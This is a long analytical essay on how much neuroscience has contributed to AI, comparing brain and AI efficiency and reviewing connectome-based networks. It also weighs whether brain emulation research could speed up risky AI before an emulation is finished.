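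Such careers make the tally harder to interpret. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, wrote his doctoral thesis on recording from networks of neurons in the retina. He later co-authored OpenAI's paper on scaling laws and, with Legg and others, the 2017 paper that brought human feedback to deep reinforcement learning. Both innovations are in the group with no influence from neuroscience. That may be correct for the ideas, but some of the people behind them had trained in neuroscience labs.

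Some of these people also drew confidence from the brain. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, argued in a talk that a large network with ten layers should be able to do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. Real neurons are slow, so the brain has time for only a few steps in that period. If artificial neurons are similar enough to real ones, a few layers should suffice. This argument would never appear in a list of innovations because it contains no new algorithm, but it was a reason to build big networks before anyone had measured a scaling law. It relied only on textbook neuroscience that was already decades old.

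David Sussillo has worked in both neuroscience and AI, spending almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta alongside an appointment at Stanford. He also signed the 2022 call for investment. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (October 2026), The Transmitter's interview with him, suggests in its introduction that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still reveal secrets useful to AI in the long term. The description of another interview with him, *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, raises the possibility that studying the brain is the only way past AI's current limits. It also mentions the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that methods relying on more computing power eventually beat those that build in human ideas. Sutton drew on animal psychology more successfully than almost anyone in AI.

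It is harder to say how much these people sped up AI. Neuroscientists who join AI companies bring mathematical and programming skills as well as knowledge of the brain, and Kaplan brought similar skills from physics. If Amodei and Sussillo had not gone into brain research, they might have entered AI from another field at about the same time. A grant for emulation research would also help train people whom AI companies might hire, even if the findings were useless to those companies. But the emulation field is small, and the companies can recruit from many larger ones.

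## Could the brain still teach AI something important?

It could, although attempts to build brain data or brain wiring into AI have so far produced modest gains, nearly all of them in small systems. The case for expecting more is that brains do some things better than AI, such as using little energy, learning from little data and continuing to learn throughout life. Zador and colleagues add physical skills, such as clearing a dinner table and washing the dishes. If any of these abilities depends on a principle that engineers don't know, finding it could matter a great deal, however little neuroscience has contributed to AI since 1990.

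### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can draw 700. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* estimates that a live conversation with ChatGPT takes at least 100 times as much power as a whole brain. But AI chips process many people's requests at once, so a fair comparison requires dividing the energy by the work done.

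Olin-Ammentorp (2025) makes this comparison for words in *More than MACs*. A brain runs on about 20 watts and people talk at about 200 words a minute, so a brain uses about 20 × 60 ÷ 200 = 6 joules on each word. In public benchmarks, language models on Nvidia's data-centre chips used less energy per word. Most of the table's figures come from the same paper, but the estimate for training a leading model comes from Zador and colleagues.

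| What is compared | Human brain or body | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power while running | 20 watts | Up to 700 watts for one H100 |
| Energy per word | About 6 joules | Less than 6 joules, if the chip serves many users at once |
| Operations per second for each watt | 3.5 to 35 trillion | Below 3.5 trillion for most of 170 chips |
| Information stored | 59 to 590 terabytes in the synapses | At most 0.288 terabytes in one of those chips or systems |
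| Energy to learn | About 22 megawatt-hours for a whole body over 25 years | About 50,000 megawatt-hours for a leading model |

AI's low energy per word depends on sharing. To produce each word, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which costs about the same whether it is serving one user or forty. The energy per word is therefore roughly

E = m + k/b,

where b is the number of users the chip serves at once, k is the cost of fetching the parameters and m is the cost of each user's own calculations. If, for illustration, m is 1 joule and k is 40 joules, a lone user costs 41 joules per word, but each of forty users costs only 2. So AI can beat the brain in a data centre and still lose badly in a robot that has a chip to itself. A brain avoids the fetching cost because its synapses store information where they use it.

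The gap in training is much larger. By the table's figures, training one leading model takes as much energy as about 2,300 people use in their first 25 years. But a developer can copy a trained model, while each person has to learn separately. Spread over 100 million users, the training energy comes to 500 watt-hours per user, about what a brain uses in a day.

Ordinary engineering is also cutting the energy that models use. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini app took 0.24 watt-hours, after a 33-fold reduction in one year. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. The savings came from measures such as using better chips, calculating with less precise numbers and running only part of a network for each request.

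Cheaper energy might not speed up AI much by itself. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a 50,000 megawatt-hour training run costs $4 million, while Zador and colleagues put the run's total cost at hundreds of millions. A principle from the brain would help developers more if it reduced the number of calculations, because they would need fewer chips. Saving energy would also help if a shortage of electricity were holding back new data centres.

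### Learning from little data

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), around 100,000 times as much.

That comparison includes only words, but children also take in visual data. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 72 terabytes through each eye. The Transmitter's essay estimates that GPT-4 was trained on dozens of terabytes of text, so by this measure the child has received at least as much data. But blind children also learn to talk, so what children see cannot explain most of the gap.

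A language model also learns far more facts and languages than a child does, and some of its data goes toward that breadth. The BabyLM contest removes this difference by limiting how much text models can train on. In 2023, its best entries trained on 100 million words and still outscored models trained on trillions. The tests dealt mostly with grammar and simple language understanding. The entries achieved this by training on the same text many times and using a well-chosen design.

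Engineers have since found other ways to get more from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues matched a standard training method with about a fifth of the data. They penalised large weights much more heavily than usual and combined the predictions of several models. This takes extra computation, which developers can buy more easily than they can find new text.

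Models can also generate their own practice. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the score of its R1-Zero model on a mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70% through reinforcement learning, without worked solutions from people. This method works well when a program can check the answers. A learning rule that needs less data would be most valuable in work such as household robotics, where examples are expensive to collect and results are slow to check.

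### Learning after training

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its developer releases it. Zador and colleagues contrast this with a physician, who improves with every patient. A model can still use whatever is in its context window, which is the text it can consult at one time. The largest windows now hold millions of tokens. Olin-Ammentorp uses an average of two tokens per word, which makes a million tokens about 42 hours of continuous talk. People keep some memories for decades without rereading anything. In 1973 the psychologist Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures over several days. When they later saw a familiar picture paired with a new one, they picked the familiar one 83% of the time.

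Developers have made up for part of this by letting models search documents and keep written notes. Zador and colleagues call these methods workarounds, because the model learns nothing. But a model that reads yesterday's notes can often continue yesterday's work, and its user may not care how it does so. These methods fail for skills that are hard to write down.

Simply continuing to train the model causes a different problem, because new learning tends to overwrite old. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on older questions. Ordinary training cut its score on the older questions by 89%. The score fell by only 11% when they changed just the few memory entries that the new facts activated most distinctively. This is a partial solution from engineering. Olin-Ammentorp notes that brains also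 update selectively, and that no method yet does this well across all the parameters of a large language model.

A principle from the brain would probably help AI most with continual learning, since engineers have good substitutes for the brain's energy efficiency and partial ones for its ability to learn from little data. Companies might still be slow to adopt continual learning, because a model that keeps changing after release is harder to test. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that such systems would be difficult to certify.

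### Putting a fly's wiring into a network

Some researchers have copied brain wiring directly instead of waiting for a theory of how brains manage all this. In June 2026, Wired's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's Core Algorithm*, a report on the startup Flourish, described a fruit fly network from Joshua Vogelstein's group at Johns Hopkins University as 10 times more efficient than a transformer. The figure appears to come from *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), where the tenfold difference is in accuracy after very little training, not energy use.

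Yu and colleagues took the connectome of a fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, and ran it as a recurrent network. They kept the connection strengths fixed and trained only the parts that feed information in and read answers out. After training on 10,000 chess games, the network solved about 60% of a set of chess puzzles, nearly ten times as many as any of the transformers they compared it with solved after the same training.

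The test favoured the fly network. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the transformers, reports that its larger models overfitted when trained on only 10,000 games, memorising examples instead of learning to play, but not when trained on 100,000. The fly network improved only from 59% to 63% as its training grew from 10,000 games to a million. It also received a diagram of every potential move, with legal moves and captures marked, whereas the transformers received a text description of the board and had to learn how the pieces move.

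Yu and colleagues didn't repeat the chess test with shuffled wiring, so the result may be due to both the diagram and the trained parts. On a set of small photographs, they did compare the connectome with a network whose fixed middle connections were random. The connectome scored 58% and the random network 52%. The researchers also had commercial interests in the idea. One of them, R. Jacob Vogelstein, was at Catalio, an investment firm that later backed Flourish.

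Researchers can test whether the wiring itself helps by shuffling the connections while leaving each neuron with the same number of inputs and outputs. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, tried this with a model of the fly's visual system that had to detect which way an edge was moving. The network with the real wiring seemed to learn faster than the one with random wiring, but both had started from weights that suited the real wiring. When both started from the same random weights, the advantage disappeared. However, the comparison covered only the first ten training steps, and the shuffling changed at most a third of the connections.

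Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, shuffled more than 99% of the connections and got the opposite result. They used the connectome of an adult male fly, with about 167,000 neurons and 25.6 million connections, and trained the strength of every connection. On addition problems that were not in the training data, with answers up to 100, the network averaged 93% accuracy with the real wiring and 68% with the shuffled wiring. On a language task with a 100-word vocabulary, the scores were 62% and 44%, compared with 17% for guessing.

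So the fly's wiring does seem to contain something useful beyond the number of partners each neuron has, though it may be something simple. About 30% of the real connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with 0.5% of the shuffled ones. If that explains the gain, engineers could add two-way connections to a network without looking at a connectome. The practical value is also doubtful, because a network with 25.6 million adjustable connections still got 7% of its sums wrong.

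*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a fly-inspired design on a larger problem. The network borrowed features of the fly's visual system, such as separate channels for light and dark, and was trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It classified 66.5% correctly, against 69.3% for ResNet18, a convolutional network from 2015. The fly-inspired network had a third as many parameters as ResNet18 but needed about four times as much computation. MobileNetV2, which Google researchers designed for phones in 2018, had already scored 72% with slightly fewer parameters than the fly-inspired network and about a twenty-fifth of its computation.

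### Adding a visual cortex or brain recordings

Imitating the early stages of primate vision has produced clearer benefits. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues placed a fixed model of the primary visual cortex in front of an ordinary convolutional network and tested it on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from about 16% to 51% on pictures deliberately altered to fool the network. It rose only from 38.8% to 40.0% on pictures with everyday faults such as blur, and fell from 75.6% to 71.7% on clean pictures.

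*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) added a model of the retina. On a smaller test with 200 categories, the two stages together improved accuracy on faulty pictures by a relative 18.5%, equivalent to going from 30% to about 36%. Accuracy on clean pictures again fell slightly. Engineers can get a similar benefit without biology by distorting the training images. AugMix, a 2019 method of this kind, cut a standard network's errors on faulty ImageNet pictures by about 15% and slightly improved its accuracy on clean ones.

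Other researchers have trained language models on brain activity. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) further trained three speech models to predict the fMRI scans of people listening to 6.4 hours of stories. The tuned models improved at most tasks, such as working out what a speaker wanted from a command, but not consistently at recognising emotions. Training on scans that didn't match the stories made the models worse, so the information in the matching scans must have helped.

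Another AI model could supply much the same information as brain recordings. When Moussa and colleagues tuned one of the speech models on the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model, that model did slightly better than the brain-tuned version on the two tasks where brain data had helped most. A developer who already has a good text model therefore gains little from brain scans. The speech models also had only about 90 million parameters each, thousands of times fewer than the largest language models. Later papers such as *BrainWavLM* (2025) concentrate on how well the tuned models predict brain activity, which matters more to neuroscientists than to AI developers.

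Each of these experiments copied the brain's wiring, its early visual processing or its activity. None replaced the way artificial networks learn with the way brains learn, so their modest results are weak evidence about whether the brain uses a better learning rule.

### Flourish and the search for a core algorithm

Flourish is looking for something that fundamental. According to Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, the company raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who had sold a company to Meta, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded it in 2025. They plan to run their own neuroscience laboratory, equipped with electron microscopes, and use its findings to build AI that needs less than a tenth of the power.

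Flourish says that a server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information. That figure is close to the ratio of their wattages, which doesn't account for how many people the chip serves. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years and hopes to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices before then. Wired also reported doubts from one of the company's advisers, Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

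The laboratory will study cortical columns, groups of neurons that run vertically through the layers of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Vernon Mountcastle, who discovered columns in the 1950s, later proposed that the same basic circuit repeats throughout the cortex. If he was right, understanding one column would explain the basic operation behind sight, speech and planning. But columns may not perform a function. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams pointed out in 2005 that some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for each eye in their visual cortex while others have almost none, with no known difference in how well they see.

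Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a version of the general cortical algorithm idea that doesn't rely on columns. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he argues that the cortex begins life knowing almost nothing and learns everything with one general-purpose method. Experiments on ferrets give this some support. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex. People also learn skills that evolution can't have prepared them for, such as driving cars and proving theorems.

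In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, Byrnes adds that the missing method is probably fairly simple, that a small team could find it, and that it would run on modest hardware. He doubts that today's language models can reach the same level. On this view, a single discovery about the brain could matter more than all twenty innovations in the tally.

The Transmitter's essay argues that animals learn quickly because they inherit much of what evolution has already worked out through the genome. The human genome holds about 0.75 gigabytes, while Olin-Ammentorp's lowest estimate for the synapses is 59 terabytes, nearly 80,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't list the synapses one by one and must contain compact rules for growing them. Like Byrnes's account, the essay implies that a short recipe for intelligence exists. Byrnes expects that recipe to be mainly a way of learning,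 while the essay suggests that much of it is a good starting point. A connectome would reveal more about the starting point than about the way of learning.

The main argument against needing either recipe is that AI is advancing quickly without them. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They do this with transformers, backpropagation and reinforcement learning, which are also general methods. The same kind of network learns from text, images and sound, so generality can't be the brain's only advantage.

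Byrnes can reply that people invented mathematics without a library of earlier mathematics to learn from, each with one lifetime of experience and a brain running on 20 watts. This shows that a more efficient way of learning is possible, but not that AI developers need it or would have to find it in a brain. They might find an equally good method through their own experiments, as they did with attention and residual connections. Flourish's five-year horizon runs to 2031, and its findings will have to improve on the AI that exists by then.

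## Would brain emulation research produce usable AI before it produces an emulation?

Research that came close to emulating a person would probably produce usable AI first. An emulation needs everything that makes people intelligent, so researchers would very likely get some of it running on a computer before the rest. But models of worms and flies, the most complete so far, have given AI developers almost nothing they can use. The danger depends mostly on which parts of the brain researchers master first and how long the rest take. An emulation project might unintentionally give AI developers the brain's algorithms, which Flourish is deliberately looking for.

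### The argument in five steps

A partial brain emulation is a model of some part or aspect of a brain, or the knowledge needed to build one, that falls short of a whole emulation. The case against emulation research runs as follows:

1. A whole emulation needs many components, including a wiring map, a model of each type of neuron, the rules by which synapses change, and a substitute for the body.
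2. Progress on these components is gradual and uneven, so researchers will have some of them long before others.
3. Some components will contain algorithms that are useful in AI on their own.
4. AI developers will find these algorithms and use them.
5. Faster AI makes a catastrophe more likely, and only a complete emulation would make one less likely. So the research does harm unless it succeeds completely.

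Even if the first four steps are right, research that might fail can still be worth doing. Let p be the chance that it leads to a complete emulation in time to help, B the amount by which that emulation would lower the risk of catastrophe, and C the amount by which partial results would raise it. Partial results come first, so the research imposes C even when it succeeds. It therefore does good on balance only if

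p × B > C.

Suppose an emulation would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. If partial results raise it by 1 point, the research breaks even at a 5% chance of producing an emulation. If they raise it by 5 points, the break-even chance is 25%. The argument therefore depends on how much partial results would help AI developers, as well as on whether those results would come first.

### How a benefit became a worry

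Early supporters of emulation saw useful partial results as a selling point. In their 2008 roadmap for the field, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed brain-inspired engineering among the benefits, with applications in pattern recognition, AI and brain-computer interfaces. Emulation also appealed to people worried about AI. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll of a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI.

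*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk by Anna Salamon on joint work with Carl Shulman, describes how emulated people could help make AI safe. If one project were four years ahead of its rivals and could run emulated people at a thousand times normal speed, its lead would give them 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures. Salamon said that emulation requires computer hardware, brain imaging, and the computational neuroscience needed to interpret the images. The neuroscience seemed the most likely bottleneck, and more funding could speed it up. But progress in all three areas would also speed up brain-like AI, and Salamon left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

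Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit opposed speeding up emulation, according to a 2012 report by Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser. They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first, and thought brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before emulation. Their deciding reason was that pushing emulation technology would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledge that the method used to collect these judgements had many shortcomings.

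One reader doubted that brain-inspired AI would arrive before an emulation, because a model of a neuron, like a transistor, leaves most of the work of building an intelligence undone. Another replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for building intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to assemble them. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the example helps only researchers who can work out how the brain is assembled.

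Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, expected a crude emulation, with a "distorted human-ish mind", to come before a faithful one. He thought the work would probably spill over into brain-inspired AI even earlier, since such AI might need only a few more basic principles from the brain. His book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, treats emulation and brain-inspired AI as coupled, so that people who try to build one may get the other.

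Bostrom thought promoting emulation research could make sense under some conditions, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. The case for promoting it is stronger if people seem unlikely to solve the problem of controlling AI, and if emulation and AI are expected at about the same time, so that a small push could change which comes first. It is also stronger for someone who is relatively unworried about brain-inspired AI and about the second transition that would follow when emulated people built de novo AI.

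A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good efficiently, drops most of these conditions and calls emulation research harmful by default. Its author thinks that a true emulation would be very helpful, but that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way would be "quite bad". The post also broadens the idea of a partial emulation to include models that don't speak, think or look like a brain. A very accurate long-term model of one neuron could qualify. The author is not a neuroscientist and says these opinions are mostly recent.

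### Why a lack of past influence doesn't settle the matter

The post's author agrees that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but says the argument doesn't depend on this. The author's explanation is that neuroscientists have had little to offer. The author argues that if a project came close to a true emulation, it would already have made powerful parts of the brain much easier to copy. The record since 1990 can't refute this, because no project has come close.

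The same condition limits the danger, because a project that makes no progress produces nothing for AI developers to take. The author thinks that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous results soon. The harm would come from projects that make serious progress and then stall. Even then, AI developers might not use the results, since they have passed over brain-like hardware and learning rules before when engineering gave them something more convenient.

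The author's case is strongest where emulation researchers plan to use machine learning to fill gaps in their data. They would have little choice with a human brain, because *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says that recording every cell in a living one will probably never be possible, for physical and ethical reasons. It proposes mapping the wiring and recording the activity of small animals' brains, training models to predict how neurons behave from their structure, and applying those models to larger brains. Simone Holler and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2021 by showing that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength, although size doesn't show how that strength will change over hours or days.

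Training can supply the missing behaviour, but it can arrive at any settings that produce it. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls a lobster's stomach, varying the strengths of its synapses and the properties of its three model neurons. About 450,000 versions produced a rhythm like a real lobster's, some with very different settings. If so many settings work for three model neurons, a model of a human brain could behave correctly in every test and still work quite differently from a real one.

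Combining pieces of a brain with ordinary machine learning weakens the safety case for emulation, which rests on copying a human mind. The post describes a model that behaves like a particular person for thirty seconds and then drifts, because the parts that learn are not human. An emulation team that built a capable system this way would also have worked out a method that AI developers could use, and those developers wouldn't need the result to resemble a particular person.

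### What the worm and fly models have produced

Four recent models allow a rough test of the argument. BAAIWorm comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which also develops large AI models. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled almost the whole fly brain. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected that brain model to a simulated body.

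| Model | Copied from the animal | Fitted or designed | What it can do | Does it learn from experience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm (2024) | Wiring and shapes of 136 of the worm's 302 neurons | Strengths of connections; link from neurons to muscles | Wriggle towards a target | No |
| Fly motion vision (2024) | Wiring among 64 types of cell | 734 numbers, through training on a motion task | Detect motion; predict how real cells respond | No, only during training |
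| Fly brain (2024) | Wiring of more than 125,000 neurons | One overall connection strength | Predict which neurons respond to tastes and touch | No |
| Eon's fly (2026) | Wiring of the fly brain | Link between the brain and an existing body model | Walk, groom and search for food | No |

No AI company is known to have built a product on any of them, including the academy that made BAAIWorm.

A wiring map alone was not enough to build BAAIWorm, a simulated worm, because synapse counts don't give the strength of a connection and often don't show whether it excites or inhibits. The team therefore adjusted the connections until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in recordings from real worms. It then fitted the connections from neurons to muscles so that the body would crawl. A real worm can learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that made it ill, but the model's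 connections stay fixed after fitting.

Lappalainen and colleagues relied even more on training. They took the wiring from the connectome, but set the unknown properties of the cells and synapses by training the network to estimate motion in films. The trained network's predictions agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies of real flies, so the kind of gap-filling that worries the post's author worked here. But it gave AI developers nothing new, because the network learned by backpropagation, which they already used, and they already had better systems for detecting motion.

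Shiu and colleagues relied far more on copying. Their model treats each neuron as a leaky bucket that fills with input, slowly drains and fires when it reaches a threshold. In simplified form, the voltage Vᵢ of neuron i follows

τ × dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + s × Σⱼ nᵢⱼ eⱼ xⱼ.

V₀ is the resting voltage, and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to it. The sum runs over every neuron j that connects to neuron i. The map supplies nᵢⱼ, the number of synapses between the two. Software that examined the microscope images supplied eⱼ, which is +1 if neuron j excites its partners and −1 if it inhibits them. xⱼ is the recent firing of neuron j, and s is the one strength the team had to fit.

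This model predicted which neurons help a fly extend its mouthparts towards sugar or clean its antennae, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions. Such a model cannot learn, because nothing in its equation changes nᵢⱼ. A simulated fly that learned would need a second equation for the learning rule. The team did not need to know that rule to build the model, so their work could not have revealed it.

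Eon's version added a body but no learning rule. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the team did not train the brain on fly behaviour. But the connectome it used covers only the brain, not the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that drive the legs. The team had to infer what the brain was trying to do and connect that to a ready-made body, so the leg movements do not come from the copied brain. Nexithon Technologies gives the fly's accuracy as 91%, measured against only a handful of behaviours.

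The same article suggests that the hardest part of intelligence to produce may be the wiring rather than the learning algorithm, and that AI companies could save computing power by copying circuits that evolution has already produced. The fly is weak evidence for this. Flies hatch able to walk, feed and groom, so we would expect their wiring to contain these behaviours, whereas humans have to learn skills such as algebra and French after birth. The fly-wired networks tested so far have also performed much worse than ordinary AI, even when researchers trained all their connections.

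The models do support the claim that progress will be uneven. Researchers have had wiring maps of the worm since 1986 and of the fly's whole brain since 2024, but they still can't accurately describe how either animal's synapses change. If learning rules continue to be the last thing researchers work out, a project could be close to an emulation before it produced anything valuable to AI developers, and the dangerous period would be short. That period could last for decades if a laboratory works out how the cortex learns while wiring maps are still incomplete.

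### Would AI developers use what they found?

AI companies would certainly look for useful algorithms in brain emulation research. Nexithon Technologies reports that within days of the release of the complete map of a male fly's nervous system in September 2026, hobbyists and researchers were running all 166,700 neurons inside video games such as *Minecraft* and *Doom*. If that map had contained a useful and easily accessible algorithm, nothing would have stopped AI companies from taking it. Christian Larsen, who works at the startup Netholabs, says its recordings of brains and behaviour are data for both constraining emulations and training foundation models. One grant for such data would serve both purposes.

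Ordinary studies of the worm's circuits have already inspired one AI company, with no emulation involved. In 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues trained a network to keep a car in its lane, using only 19 control neurons arranged in a pattern borrowed from the worm's nervous system. A separate convolutional network processed the camera images. Lechner and Hasani later helped to found Liquid AI, which sells small, efficient language models. The company's 2025 language models combined short convolutions with the kind of attention used in transformers, and kept little of the worm-inspired design.

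So AI developers are willing to borrow from brains, but what they borrow has to compete with methods they already have. In a discussion under the 2026 post, one reader argued that leaks from emulation research hardly matter, because AI companies have no trouble improving their models without it. The author replied that the plan to save the world with an emulation assumes the opposite, since an emulated person could outpace AI only by having some important ability that AI lacks. If that ability exists, the project will have put parts of it into a computer before the emulation is finished, and AI developers will want those parts. Otherwise, the emulated person has no advantage over AI.

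This is a good answer to people who want emulations for their abilities, but it works less well against those who want them for their values. An emulated person who is no more capable than the best AI might still be worth having, because other people understand that person's motives and can judge whom to trust with a difficult decision. In that case, AI developers could have little use for the part of the emulation that makes it valuable.

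### Can researchers copy a brain without understanding it?

If researchers can emulate a brain without understanding how it works, an emulation project might never produce a principle that AI developers could use. *Against Whole Brain Emulation* cites the economist Robin Hanson, who compares emulating a brain with emulating a computer processor. A programmer can run an old program on a new machine without knowing how the program works, as long as the emulator imitates the old machine correctly. Similarly, a scan would copy the large-scale structure of a mature brain without anyone working out what it does. Bostrom also thought that emulation would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

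An accurate copy of a system can run without revealing how the system works, even to people who can inspect every part. In 2010 a group photographed the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, traced its wiring from the images and simulated its 3,510 transistors well enough to run the game *Donkey Kong*. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied the simulation with standard methods from neuroscience, such as disabling one transistor at a time. They found transistors that *Donkey Kong* needed and two other games didn't, but the methods failed to reveal how the chip processes information.

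But engineers already knew how transistors work. Neurons come in thousands of types and, unlike transistors, change with experience. *Against Whole Brain Emulation* objects to Hanson's comparison on related grounds. Emulators are worth writing because they are much simpler than the programs that run on them. A brain emulator would have to include accurate models of neurons and synapses, which could be a large part of the difficulty.

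Steven Byrnes, who thinks the cortex learns in a fairly simple, general-purpose way, argues that researchers will have to understand the brain before they can emulate it. A connectome omits much that may matter, such as chemical signals that spread outside synapses, gene activity inside each neuron, and the glial cells that surround neurons. Nobody can measure and simulate all of this, so researchers must decide what to keep, and he thinks they can do that only if they know what the circuit is for. Every scan will also contain errors, and a team that doesn't know what a circuit does will struggle to tell which errors are harmless. Byrnes cites Randal Koene, a neuroscientist and longtime advocate of emulation, in support of the view that understanding would precede emulation.

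Once researchers understand the brain that well, an AI developer has less left to do than an emulation team. If one piece is still missing, the developer can substitute anything that works, while the team needs the piece that the scanned person had. The developer can also redesign the algorithm to suit computer chips. If the emulation team did that, it would have to translate the person's existing memories into the new form without losing any. Byrnes thinks that if complete human connectomes had already been recorded when researchers reached this understanding, emulation and brain-inspired AI could arrive at nearly the same time. Otherwise he expects brain-inspired AI to come first.

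The fly and worm models suggest that Byrnes is right about learning but too pessimistic about reflexes. Shiu and colleagues copied circuits for feeding and grooming with very little theory, but nobody has done the same for an animal's ability to learn. Researchers could take a middle path between blind copying and full understanding by measuring exactly how a synapse changes without knowing what the change achieves for the whole brain. By 1998, experiments had shown that many synapses grow stronger when one neuron fires just before the other and weaker when the order is reversed. AI researchers have known about this rule for decades, but it has not been enough to give AI a better way to learn. Networks that learn only from such timing remain far behind those trained with backpropagation.

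Another answer, from the 2026 post, is that AI developers can use a copy that nobody understands. Suppose a project emulates a mouse as a step towards emulating a person. Somebody else could take the model, enlarge its cortex many times over and train it with machine learning. The enlarged version might be harmful even though the original mouse emulation would be harmless. Anyone who could copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of one, so a promise not to study the copy would not prevent this.

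Byrnes considers this possibility remote, because a simulation that copies every detail without understanding would run far too slowly to be useful, and speeding it up requires understanding. The evidence so far supports his view, since networks built from fly wiring have not become competitive AI after training. But those tests copied only the connections. Nobody has tested a copy of a piece of mammalian cortex that includes its real learning rules, because the data needed to make one don't exist.

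### Could a secret project go straight to the end?

Supporters of emulation sometimes propose keeping everything private until the emulation works. The fourth step of the argument would then fail, because AI developers can't use findings they don't know about. Secrecy could also protect the lead that Salamon hoped to turn into thousands of years of thinking time. Salamon noted that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb.

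Even the wartime bomb project, which was about as secret as a large project can be, had a physicist, Klaus Fuchs, who was passing its designs to the Soviet Union. That project lasted only a few years and needed results just once. An emulation project would probably take much longer, and a single departing employee could take away a learning rule that fits on one page.

Secrecy is also difficult because the field shares its work. FlyWire and the male fly map are public, and teams rely on one another's data, software and proofreaders. A secret project could use these resources without giving anything back, but it wouldn't have outside researchers to find its mistakes. It would also need funding for a long time with no results to show. A company would feel pressure to sell something before it finished an emulation, and the obvious product is an AI model.

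The post adds that news of success can spread even when the method doesn't. If rivals learn that a piece of cortex has been made to work in a computer, they know the approach is worth funding. Secrecy could still delay the spread of some findings. A project might publish its microscope designs but withhold its results on learning, which is easier than hiding everything. But a plan that is safe only if nothing leaks before the emulation is finished requires better secrecy than the bomb project achieved.

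### Would an emulation that can't learn be safer to build?

Another proposal is to copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave every connection fixed. The model would apply what the scanned person already knew, but it would contain no learning rule for AI developers to use. Byrnes makes a similar argument in favour of connectomes, which mostly record what a brain has already learned. Language models are already good at applying existing knowledge, so he thinks a crude emulation of what people know would add little to AI.

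But the emulation might not be much use to anyone else either. Henry Molaison lost one kind of learning when an operation in 1953 removed most of both his hippocampi. He could hold a conversation and do crosswords, but he forgot new events within minutes if something distracted him. He still learned some physical skills, because other parts of his brain kept changing. An emulation whose synapses never changed would be worse off, because it could hold a thought only for as long as its neurons kept that thought active.

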